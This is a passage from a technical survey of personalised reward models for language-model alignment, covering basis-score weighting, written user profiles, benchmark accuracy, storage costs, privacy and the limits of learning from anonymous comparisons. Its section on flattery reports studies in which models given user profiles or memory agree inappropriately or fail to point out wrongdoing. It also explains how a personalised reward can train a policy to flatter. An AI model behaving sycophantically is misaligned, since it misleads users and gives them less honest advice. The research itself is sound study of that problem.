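| (6, 1) | (1, 2) | $w_2 < 5w_1$ | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| (1, 3) | (4, 2) | $w_2 > 3w_1$ | 0.75 to 0.83 |
| (7, 0) | (0, 2) | $w_2 < 3.5w_1$ | 0.75 to 0.78 |

This assumes that the user never makes a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with weights of 0.23 and 0.77 would make the first choice in the table only 58% of the time, and someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would make it 25% of the time, so that choice favours the first set of weights by little more than two to one. In practice, the methods look for the weights that make all the user's choices most probable, and they need more than four choices to do so.

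Good questions reduce the number of answers needed. After the first two rows of the table, asking the user to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 1) would be pointless, because every remaining value of $w_2$ predicts the same choice. Shenfeld and colleagues select the pair whose predicted outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. If $d_s$ is the difference in basis scores between the two replies in question $s$, and $p_s$ is the predicted probability of choosing the first, they compute

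$$H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,d_s d_s^\top + cI$$

where $c$ is a small constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. They then look for a pair whose difference $d$, for a given length, makes $d^\top H^{-1} d$ as large as possible. After the first question above, where $d$ was (−2, 1), the best next difference is along (1, 2), at right angles to it. That means comparing a reply that is both detailed and warm with one that is neither. This is a sensible question when weights can be negative, because someone who dislikes both qualities equally would also have preferred (0, 1) to (2, 0). In one of their experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

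The labels "detail" and "warmth" are only for illustration. *Reward Basis Decomposition* points out that when weights are unrestricted, developers can mix the basis scores and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. The data therefore don't determine what an individual basis score means. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) makes a similar criticism of other methods that learn hidden preference components: they predict choices better, but leave open whether the components are coherent or correspond to anything people would recognise.

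### When the user cares about something outside the basis

Suppose another user cares only about humour, which neither basis score measures. If two replies have the same scores for detail and warmth, the model gives them equal rewards whatever the weights are, so it can't predict which one the user will choose.

A preference for humour can also look like a preference for something the model does measure. Suppose the user picks a funny reply scored (1, 2) over a serious one scored (3, 0), and then a funny reply scored (0, 3) over a serious one scored (6, 1). With LoRe's weights, these choices imply a weight on warmth above 0.75. Offered a funny reply scored (2, 0) and a serious one scored (0, 2), the user picks the funny one, but the model predicts the serious one. If humour is unrelated to either score, more comparisons push unrestricted weights towards zero. The model then predicts that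 the user chooses almost at random, even though they always pick the funny reply.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robotics paper, describes any finite set of features as a truncation of the infinite set needed to express every possible reward. Adding more basis scores helps, but Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many, the model can become a set of separate reward models, one per rater, bringing back the original shortage of data.

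How well personalisation works also depends on how developers learn the basis. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, trained without rater identities. For their simulated users, this did no better than no personalisation. Training a network on pooled labels does little to preserve features on which people's preferences cancel out.

### Written profiles

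A language model can also describe the user in words. Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, typically starts from 5 to 15 past choices and has three steps:

1. A language model sees pairs of responses, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it has held back.
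2. The language model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
3. With the persona as context, the method repeats the first step to find the most informative past choices to use as examples.

The persona and examples then go into the prompt of a reward model or a language model used as a judge. Users can read their own persona, which they can't usefully do with a latent vector, and developers can reuse it with a different model.

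The method has to work out why the user made a choice, which Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. Someone who picks the warm reply to the nervous presenter may like its tone, or its advice to do only one practice run. The held-back choices are meant to rule out wrong explanations, but there are so few that a wrong explanation can easily survive. With three held-back choices, an explanation that is no better than chance has a one in eight chance of predicting them all correctly, and the chance that at least one of ten such explanations does so is 74%. In Ryan and colleagues' tests with their largest model, the examples of past choices improved predictions, but the persona alone didn't.

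*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates a new user profile for every request. The model uses the user's history and any stated preferences to describe what the user probably wants in that situation and to list weighted criteria for scoring the candidate responses. It first learns from examples of such evaluations. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for ranking the user's preferred response higher and for writing criteria that cover the user's explicit preferences.

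To reduce noise, P-GenRM generates several sets of criteria for the user and also scores the responses using the preferences of similar users. The final score is the user's own average plus the similar users' average, so the two count equally. Suppose a blunt reply averages 7 and a warm reply 5 under one user's criteria, but they average 4 and 8 under those of similar users. The warm reply wins by 13 to 11. Using similar users' preferences helps when someone has given little feedback, but it can overrule a person with unusual tastes, much as a group reward can.

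### Do preferences vary along only a few dimensions?

All these methods assume that a small amount of information about a person is enough to predict their choices. For weighted sums, this means assuming that preferences vary along few dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six basis scores on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. But PRISM's participants judged different conversations, and the researchers needed labels from different people on the same ones, so they had language models play the participants and supply those labels. They also allowed only 40 answers per user, so a seventh basis score may have failed to help because there was too little data to estimate its weight.

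*Reward Basis Decomposition* reports a more direct test with real choices. It splits each user's weights into a part shared across the population and a personal deviation, then sets the deviation to zero. This changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Personal weights also showed no benefit for people with at least 200 comparisons or for PRISM's participants. LoRe's published accuracies are not good evidence that personal weights help, because the released code formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones, so the model could tell them apart without learning anyone's preferences.

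The researchers don't conclude that everyone wants the same thing. As a check, they planted opposite preferences for two groups in the PRISM data, and their method found them. However, they planted these preferences in a frozen reward model's embeddings, so the method was certain to have access to them. The embeddings may lack the features on which real people differ, which would fit Barreto and colleagues' result with pooled features. A small number of dimensions may be enough, but researchers haven't shown that current models have found the right ones.

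### Do the training users cover those dimensions?

Someone in the training data has to care about a dimension before the model can learn it. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out how diverse the users must be. Let $d$ be an error in the basis scores of a response. It changes user $u$'s reward by $w_u^\top d$, so the average squared change across users is

$$d^\top G\,d, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^\top\big]$$

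If this is above zero for every possible error, every error is visible to at least one user, and the users are diverse enough. The exact condition is weaker because it only concerns errors that could change which response is best for some user.

Kang proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the fastest kind of learning. When it holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates loses a limited total reward through wrong recommendations, however long it runs. When it fails, the worst-case loss for any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

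Barely meeting the condition may not help much. If half the users have weights (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), an error of size 1 changes their rewards by about 0.71 on average (root mean square). If the weights are instead (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the users still cover both dimensions, but the hardest error of that size to detect changes their rewards by only 0.06. Detecting it would take very roughly 150 times as many comparisons.

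Kang assumes that weighted sums describe everyone's rewards exactly and that each user's best response beats the others by a clear margin. The theorems cover a fixed, finite set of users, so they don't directly apply to new users, and Kang tested them only in simulation. The condition would be hard to check in practice, because developers learn the dimensions from the same people whose diversity they want to measure. If none of those people cares about humour, nothing in their data would lead the model to learn a dimension for it.

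Barreto and colleagues show why recruiting more people can be better than asking the same people more questions. For $m$ raters who each label $n$ pairs, their bound on the gap between a model's training error and its true error is, when $m$ is large, approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\Big(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\Big)}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the model's error across one person's choices, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of its average error from person to person, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. More labels per person reduce only the contribution of $V_{\text{within}}$, so with a fixed set of raters the bound never reaches zero. If the two variances are equal, 1,000 people labelling 10 pairs each give a bound about a third as large as 100 people labelling 100 pairs each. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound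 is smallest with one label per person, but one choice is very weak evidence of a person's weights, so a developer has to balance the number of people against the number of labels from each.

### Do past choices predict new situations?

A user may want different things in different situations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers short answers while driving but more expressive ones in casual conversation. This is an objection to giving each person one fixed profile, although a weighted sum can handle some variation because its basis scores depend on the prompt. If one basis score is higher for short answers only when the user is driving, the weights can stay the same. But the model has to learn such a score from people who share that pattern, so it may not fit someone with an unusual combination of preferences, like the earlier user who wanted simple explanations of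 tax but technical ones of chemistry. P-GenRM can write different criteria for tax and chemistry, but it still has to infer them from the user's past choices.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers, using 15 comparisons to learn each person's weights and the next 15 to evaluate the results. The volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's originals 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, but all 30 prompts came from the same test set, so the study didn't test a change of situation like the one in Zhang and colleagues' example. The volunteers also didn't compare the answers personalised for them with ones personalised for somebody else, so some of the gain may have come from changes that most people would like.

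### Does each person have a stable reward?

The formulas treat $r_u$ as something that exists before anyone asks about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on psychological research to argue that in unfamiliar situations people often form their preferences while reflecting on them. The paper's system therefore has a language model discuss examples of an AI agent's behaviour with the user. The model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. Users who change their minds can go through the examples again. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

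Blair and colleagues ran two small studies. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a simple game was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Seven people in the first study and one in the second took the extra round. In interviews, some participants said the examples or the system's suggestions had changed their criteria, while others said their criteria had stayed the same.

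The reflective conversations improved predictions of participants' judgements by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, compared with a similar system without them. Part of the improvement may be because participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. If a suggestion from the system changed what someone meant by "respectful", a model given the conversation would have an advantage in predicting the new labels. The studies also concerned game agents and cars, and people may have less settled views about these than about the tone of a chatbot's reply.

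If preferences change in this way, a personalised reward has the same problem within one person that a shared reward has across a population. Suppose someone's weights on detail and warmth are 0.7 and 0.3 before reflection, and 0.23 and 0.77 afterwards. Fitting one model to choices from both periods will give weights in between, which don't match the person's preferences in either period. Recording when each choice was made would let developers separate the two periods, but they would still have to decide which preferences the system should serve.

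## How accurate are personalised reward models, and what do they cost?

Researchers usually test a personalised reward model by checking how well it predicts which of two replies a particular person chose. They can test a shared reward model the same way, without giving it any information about the person. If the personalised model isn't more accurate, the personal data the developer collected hasn't improved its predictions.

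### Tests on real users

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from real people's choices on Chatbot Arena and in PRISM. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, so that a model could learn from some of a person's choices and be tested on the others. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove cases on which reasonable people wouldn't disagree, such as a request to sort seven numbers. Its labels matched the researchers' own 83% of the time. Finally, they had five language models judge each remaining pair of responses and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed.

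| Step | Chatbot Arena: pairs (users) | PRISM: pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| At least five pairs per user | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| The five models did not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

This filtering favours personalisation because it removes the pairs in which one response is plainly better, most of which a shared reward gets right. The filtering makes sense for comparing personalised methods with each other, but the scores don't measure accuracy in ordinary use.

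Zhang and colleagues, who developed P-GenRM, later retested the main methods on the same benchmark, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The methods included GPO (group preference optimisation), which trains a small network to predict someone's choices from a few earlier ones, and PAL, which treats each user as a mixture of a few typical users. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

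| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 67.2 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| GPO | 57.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1 | 59.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Shared reward with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 72.1 | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 |

Three of the personalised methods did worse than the shared reward, by 4 to 13 points. Some of that gap comes from the training data. The shared reward doesn't need users' histories, so it was trained on the unfiltered data, while the filtered Chatbot Arena data has only 23 training users. Still, a developer would face the same choice, because data from people with little history is much easier to get. Adding SynthesizeMe's profiles to the shared reward made little difference, and Ryan and colleagues say the improvements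 in their own tests were within the margin of error.

P-GenRM beat the shared reward in all four columns, by 2 to 5.5 points. Some of this lead may come from its written reasoning, which it first learned from examples by OpenAI's o3 model, rather than from personalisation. A better check is a test in which the 8B version scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, without the user's own. Accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. The user's own choices therefore seem to matter, although the drop could also occur because other people's preferences are worse than no information at all.

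The gain in everyday use is probably much smaller. If P-GenRM's 8B model has the same lead on all the pairs the filters kept and no lead on the pairs they removed, its overall advantage among users with at least five comparisons would be about 0.7 points on both datasets.

Average accuracy can hide larger gains for users with unusual preferences. Zhang and colleagues sorted the PRISM comparisons into clusters of similar preferences, each with 18 to 930 comparisons, and gave every cluster equal weight. P-GenRM's 8B model scored 65.2%, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy. The 70B shared reward scored 60.6%, nearly 3 points below its ordinary accuracy, so it did worse on the smaller clusters. The clusters come from P-GenRM's own descriptions of users, which may have raised its score.

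### When both replies are good

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses replies generated for the benchmark. Its questions come from Stack Exchange websites, and were chosen because the people asking had also described what they needed. An earlier project had turned these descriptions into lists of requirements. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that met the requirements and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first reply higher.

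None of the tested models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% to 76%. The models were told nothing about the user in these tests. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the user's requirements, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Ma and colleagues conclude that leading models struggle with personalisation, but these scores show that the difficulty is in working out a user's criteria, since the models can apply them once they have them.

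Adding the user's past questions directly to the prompt lowered general models' scores. Their scores improved when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements, and were often higher than with no history. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test how well a method learns from repeated choices.

Even the scores without user information are hard to interpret. Human raters gave the correct replies an average of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6, so a model could raise its score somewhat by picking the more helpful reply. A simple classifier that saw only how often each reply used words such as "the" and "of" scored 61% to 65%. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style isn't enough to identify the correct reply, but GPT-5.1 did only slightly better, at 65% to 71%.

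High accuracy also doesn't guarantee better responses. Ma and colleagues used six of the reward models to choose among 16 sampled responses and, separately, to train a small language model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy led to the second-best responses in both tests. The rank correlations between accuracy and response quality were 0.26 and 0.37, which is weak evidence of a relationship with only six models. Zhang and colleagues report that an 8B model trained with P-GenRM wrote better personalised replies than an untrained 70B model, according to three AI judges. They didn't compare it with an 8B model trained on a shared reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

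### The benefit depends on how much people disagree

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight approaches on three datasets with very different levels of disagreement. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposed tastes in expertise, detail and style. TL;DR is OpenAI's summarisation data, of which the study used only the judgements of the five annotators who had judged the most summaries. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users.

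| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The methods included a shared reward, a separate reward model for each user, a shared model that receives the user's identity, and a language model that looks up the user's most relevant past choices. Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, where users disagree most, and the gap between methods there reached 36%. The language model that looked up past choices was close to random guessing on all three datasets. The other methods performed about equally well on TL;DR.

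Dong and colleagues explain this pattern by the "room for personalization", the gap between a shared reward's accuracy and how consistently people repeat their own choices. They suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%. If so, a shared reward that always matched the TL;DR majority would leave at most 3 to 9 points to gain for each annotator. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so experiments with them overstate the possible gain. Newer methods are still sometimes tested on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports accuracy on three benchmarks, including PersonalLLM, which simulates its users.

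The best method on all three datasets learned a code for each user alongside preferences that everyone shares. It beat separate reward models by up to 6%. But for one PersonalLLM user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, the shared reward failed, the best method helped only partly, and a separate model worked better. A developer who picks a method by its average accuracy could therefore choose one that serves the most unusual users less well. The separate models in this experiment had thousands of labels per user, though, which real users won't supply.

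### The personalisation tax

Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalising a reward model makes it worse at recognising safe responses and sound reasoning. They took a model trained to recognise both, fine-tuned it on one user's choices at a time, and measured it on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. After training on TL;DR, its safety and reasoning scores stayed about the same. After training on P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM, it predicted the user's choices much better, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. They call this loss a "personalization tax".

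The simulated users in P-SOUPS differ over style and level of detail, not over whether the assistant should help with something dangerous, so the loss of safety there probably doesn't reflect what they wanted. More likely, fine-tuning changed the model's scores on prompts that the user's choices didn't cover.

The size of the loss may not carry over to other methods. Dong and colleagues measured it by retraining a reward model for each user, and found it only on two synthetic datasets. Forgetting is less of a risk for methods that keep a shared network fixed and fit only a few weights per user. These methods could still give safety too little weight if its weight can vary between users. A developer could leave safety out of the personal part of the score, but would then have to decide which preferences count as safety.

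### Labels, computing and privacy

How many labels a method needs from each user depends on how much it has already learned about people in general. P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one past choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two, it did worse than the shared reward, which scored 67.2%. Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe gained about 0.8 points for each extra choice on Chatbot Arena when a language model used its profiles to judge responses. On PRISM, extra choices didn't help in the same way, perhaps because they often came from the same conversation.

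Most people don't supply even that much. Of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users, 92% had made fewer than five comparisons. Experiments often use more. The Reddit summary test in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, uses 50 labelled pairs from each new user. Dong and colleagues tried 30 to 300 pairs for new users on PersonalLLM, and GPO came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on far more data. But on PersonalRewardBench, which has real users, GPO did worse than a shared reward.

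For a new user with no history, the system can use a shared reward, ask questions, or borrow from similar users. Dong and colleagues found that giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the shared reward. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, drawing on eight similar users as well as the user's own history gave the best results, but drawing on 16 lowered accuracy by more than 3 points, presumably because the extra users were less similar. People unlike anyone in the training data have no close match to borrow from.

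Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on Stack Exchange users it hadn't trained on, giving it three past interactions for each. It ranked six language models by the quality of their answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with those from AI judges across three subject areas. A much larger general model reached 0.619. With only six models to rank, the smallest possible change in the correlation for one subject area would produce that difference.

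The storage needed per user depends on the design. A separate 8B reward model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 16 petabytes for a million users. An adapter, a small set of changes to a shared model, takes about 55 megabytes at the size Ryan and colleagues used, or 55 terabytes for a million users. A weighted sum with six personal weights takes 24 bytes, or 24 megabytes for a million users, which is a strong practical argument for weighted sums.

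Reward models that write out their reasoning need more computation each time they run. On eight A100 processors, P-GenRM took 14 minutes to score the Chatbot Arena test set. Its most accurate version, which combines many sets of criteria, took 23 minutes and was about 3 points more accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number directly, may be faster. The difference adds up in reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores a very large number of responses.

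The privacy risk is harder to quantify. Dong and colleagues don't measure it, though they say real systems would need strong safeguards. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives one indication of it. The researchers collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 US students and asked two models to infer each student's political views from the conversations. The students rated the inferences at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. A system can therefore learn sensitive things that users never stated, and a plain-language profile would make them easy to read if it leaked.

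### The RLHF trilemma

A more sweeping claim about cost comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that RLHF faces a trilemma. No system, they say, can represent diverse values accurately, stay affordable to train, and remain robust to manipulation and changing conditions. They call a policy ε-representative if

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_h[V_h(\pi)] - \hat V(\pi)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

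where $V_h(\pi)$ is the value of policy π to person $h$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ is the estimate from the reward model. "Affordable" means that the data and computation grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A policy is δ-robust if it stays above a minimum average value with probability at least $1-\delta$ when conditions change.

The paper claims to prove that combining high representativeness with high robustness takes a number of operations that grows like $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. It contains definitions, an informal statement of the result and what it calls "complexity sketches", but no full proof and no experiments. The stated bound also has $n$ in its denominator. Elsewhere in the paper $n$ is the population size, so read literally the bound gets weaker as the population grows, which is the opposite of what the paper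 argues.

The definition of representativeness is also weaker than the name suggests. It requires only an accurate estimate of the average value, so a policy that serves a minority terribly still qualifies if the estimate is right. If people could report their utility on a common scale from 0 to 1, fewer than 20,000 randomly chosen people would be enough to estimate the average for any one policy to within 0.01, whatever the size of the population. Finding the best policy is harder, but Sahoo and colleagues don't show that it takes exponential effort.

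Their informal argument is more plausible. Choosing similar annotators makes labels cheaper and more consistent but leaves people out, while recruiting more widely makes it easier for someone to slip in misleading labels. They recommend that developers state which goal they compromised on and why, which is sensible advice whether or not the trilemma is a theorem.

### Flattery and narrowed information

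All the accuracy figures above count a prediction as correct if it matches what the user chose or asked for. If someone usually picks flattering replies, an accurate personalised reward model will score flattery highly, and a policy trained on it can give that user less honest advice than one trained on a less accurate shared reward. Suppose a user picks the flattering reply over the candid one 90% of the time, while people in general pick it 40% of the time. Under the earlier formula, with λ = 1 and a starting model equally likely to give either reply, a policy trained on the personal reward flatters this user 90% of the time, compared with 40% for one trained on the shared reward.

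Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Jain and colleagues tested whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic when it has information about its user. They didn't train it on a personalised reward, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models. They used their students' conversations to generate new replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and measured how often the replies failed to point out any wrongdoing. A memory profile of the student increased this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Some of the increase may come from long conversations in general, because synthetic conversations unrelated to the student raised the rate by 9% for Gemini and 15% for Llama.

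In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for simulated users. Since a user may be right, they counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and was about the same at medium and high stakes. Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile fitting the user.

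*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports more mixed results. When judging moral dilemmas, seven of nine models used more emotionally validating language with personalisation, but they didn't systematically change whom they blamed. When giving open-ended advice, they offered more emotional support but were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. A warmer tone can be what the user needs, as with the nervous presenter, and doesn't have to come with worse advice.

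Personalisation can also narrow the information people get. Jain and colleagues asked students to rate explanations of political topics written with and without their conversation history. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations reflected that student's views more closely, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. The study didn't test whether this changed anyone's beliefs. Ryan and colleagues cite research finding that recommender systems can influence users' opinions, and warn that language models may have more scope to do so. Another risk is that an assistant will confirm something the user wrongly claims to have told it, and *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests for this.

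One reply is that users should control their own profiles. Ryan and colleagues argue that a profile in plain language lets people see how the system is influencing them and intervene, though they don't test this. A user could delete a wrong inference, switch the profile off before asking a medical question, or ask for more criticism. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, removing the profile would have eliminated the 7-point increase in inappropriate agreement. Past conversations also raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points without any profile, so users would need to control those too.

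Letting users correct their profiles helps only if the profiles are accurate enough to be worth checking. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare SynthesizeMe's profiles with what PRISM's users had said they wanted from an AI. With the largest model, 56% of profiles strongly matched what the right person had said, but 46% to 47% also strongly matched what a randomly chosen person had said. Many of these profiles are apparently too generic for users to find much to correct.

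The people who most need correction may be the least likely to ask for it. Even without profiles, the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with simulated users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for those who seemed open to it. User control protects people from personalisation they don't want, but someone who enjoys flattery can use the same settings to get more of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems could instead withhold the profile when a question calls for factual correction. This would protect these users too, but it would override a preference that the reward model had learned correctly.

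## What can preference comparisons not reveal, however they are modelled?

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Many preference datasets consist of single comparisons with no record of who made them, and such data don't identify the average reward of a response. Suppose people choose between the warm and blunt replies to the nervous presenter according to the Bradley-Terry model, and compare three populations:

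| Population | Preferences | Share choosing warm | Average advantage of warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Everyone values the replies equally | 50% | 0 |
| Strong minority for warm | 32.4% prefer warm by 4, 67.6% prefer blunt by 1 | 50% | +0.62 |
| Strong minority for blunt | 32.4% prefer blunt by 4, 67.6% prefer warm by 1 | 50% | −0.62 |

When a minority strongly wants warmth, its members choose the warm reply 98% of the time and everyone else chooses it 27% of the time, for 50% overall. If each label comes from a different anonymous person, each reply has an independent 50% chance of being chosen in all three populations. Even a million labels would let us confirm only that percentage, and we still couldn't tell whether the warm reply is better, worse or neither.

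The cause is the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. A reward difference of 4 moves the chance of choosing a reply only about twice as far from 50% as a difference of 1 does (48 percentage points rather than 23). Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear if the chance rose in a straight line with the reward difference, because we could then calculate the average difference from the win rate. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so the line has to flatten somewhere.

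Shirali and colleagues prove the general result that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how responses rank by average reward if there are at least two responses and two types of user, and choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards. They credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with an earlier version for people who always choose the response they value more, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with one for the Bradley-Terry model.

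The theorem rules out a method that works for every population. A developer with good reason to exclude some populations may still be able to learn the average, for example when disagreement is only independent noise. A policy can also do fairly well on average without the exact ranking.

### Indifferent, divided or undecided?

Some developers care about how unequally a response treats people as well as its average reward. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one binary comparison per person can't identify the distribution of preferences, even if every reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has exactly opposite weights, $-w$. If $d$ is the difference in features between two responses, the share choosing the first is

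$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w^\top d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-w^\top d) = \tfrac12$$

This holds for every pair of responses and every $w$, including zero. Even with unlimited data on every pair, we therefore could not tell whether people are indifferent or strongly divided, or what divides them.

Halpern and colleagues explain why one comparison per person isn't enough to pursue egalitarian objectives. Suppose one reply gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities, is higher for the first reply. Each reply wins half the comparisons, as would happen if both gave everyone 2. A developer with one comparison per person therefore can't tell whether either reply benefits people unequally.

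*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three explanations for a 50/50 split: people answer inconsistently, they hold lasting opposed views, or they have no preference but have to pick anyway. Anonymous forced choices identify only the share of choices each reply receives. If 70% of choices favour the warm reply, everyone might choose it with probability 70%, or 70% of people might always choose it. Or 40% might always choose it while the other 60% have no preference and pick at random.

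A developer would want to average out the noise if people answer inconsistently, may want to personalise the reward model if they have lasting disagreements, and might ask a better question if they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test using only anonymous forced choices can reliably tell such cases apart when they produce the same win rate.

### Asking the same person again

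Repeating a question to the same annotator separates inconsistency from lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by scoring the two possible answers +1 and −1 and taking the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers, then

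$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \tfrac12 \times \text{lasting disagreement}$$

This could settle the earlier question of what a 73% agreement rate means. If everyone shares a ranking but makes mistakes 16% of the time, people will repeat their own earlier answers only 73% of the time. If people instead have fixed preferences that split 84/16, they will always give the same answer.

The formula assumes that the two answers are independent once the person's preferences are fixed. If an annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it, a random choice will look like a stable preference. Repeats also can't show how many people had no preference, which requires a "no preference" option that annotators use honestly. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and this option together identify the overall lean, the lasting disagreement and the share of people without a preference.

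They tested this only on synthetic data. Measuring one question precisely could also be expensive. If the lasting disagreement and the share without a preference are each at least 0.1 away from the cut-offs a developer uses to decide what to do, their guarantee of choosing correctly with 95% probability requires about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 ordinary labels and 1,000 labels with the "no preference" option. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a developer would probably have to pool data from many questions.

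Even perfect data from two repeats don't identify average reward. For the three populations above, repeated answers would look like this:

| | Indifferent | Strong minority for warm | Strong minority for blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is "warm" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two answers from one person agree | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| Three answers from one person are all "warm" | 12.5% | 32% | 26% |

Two answers from each person show that people differ, but not which reply has the higher average. A third answer from each person separates the two divided populations. If developers know that there are only two types of people, three answers from each person are enough to work out the size and preferences of each type, but more types require more answers from each person.

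Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person for a more modest purpose, which is to estimate the variance of people's preferences and use it to correct the training loss. They prove that no standard estimator can recover this variance from anonymous data, but that two labels per person are enough to estimate it approximately. In a small simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward. The correction can't distinguish the two divided populations in the table, because they have the same variance.

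### Two questions under linear utilities

Asking each person two different questions can reveal much more, if utilities have a simple enough structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with the list of weights having length 1. It also assumes that people always choose the response they value more, and that developers can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any chosen direction. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to identify average welfare.

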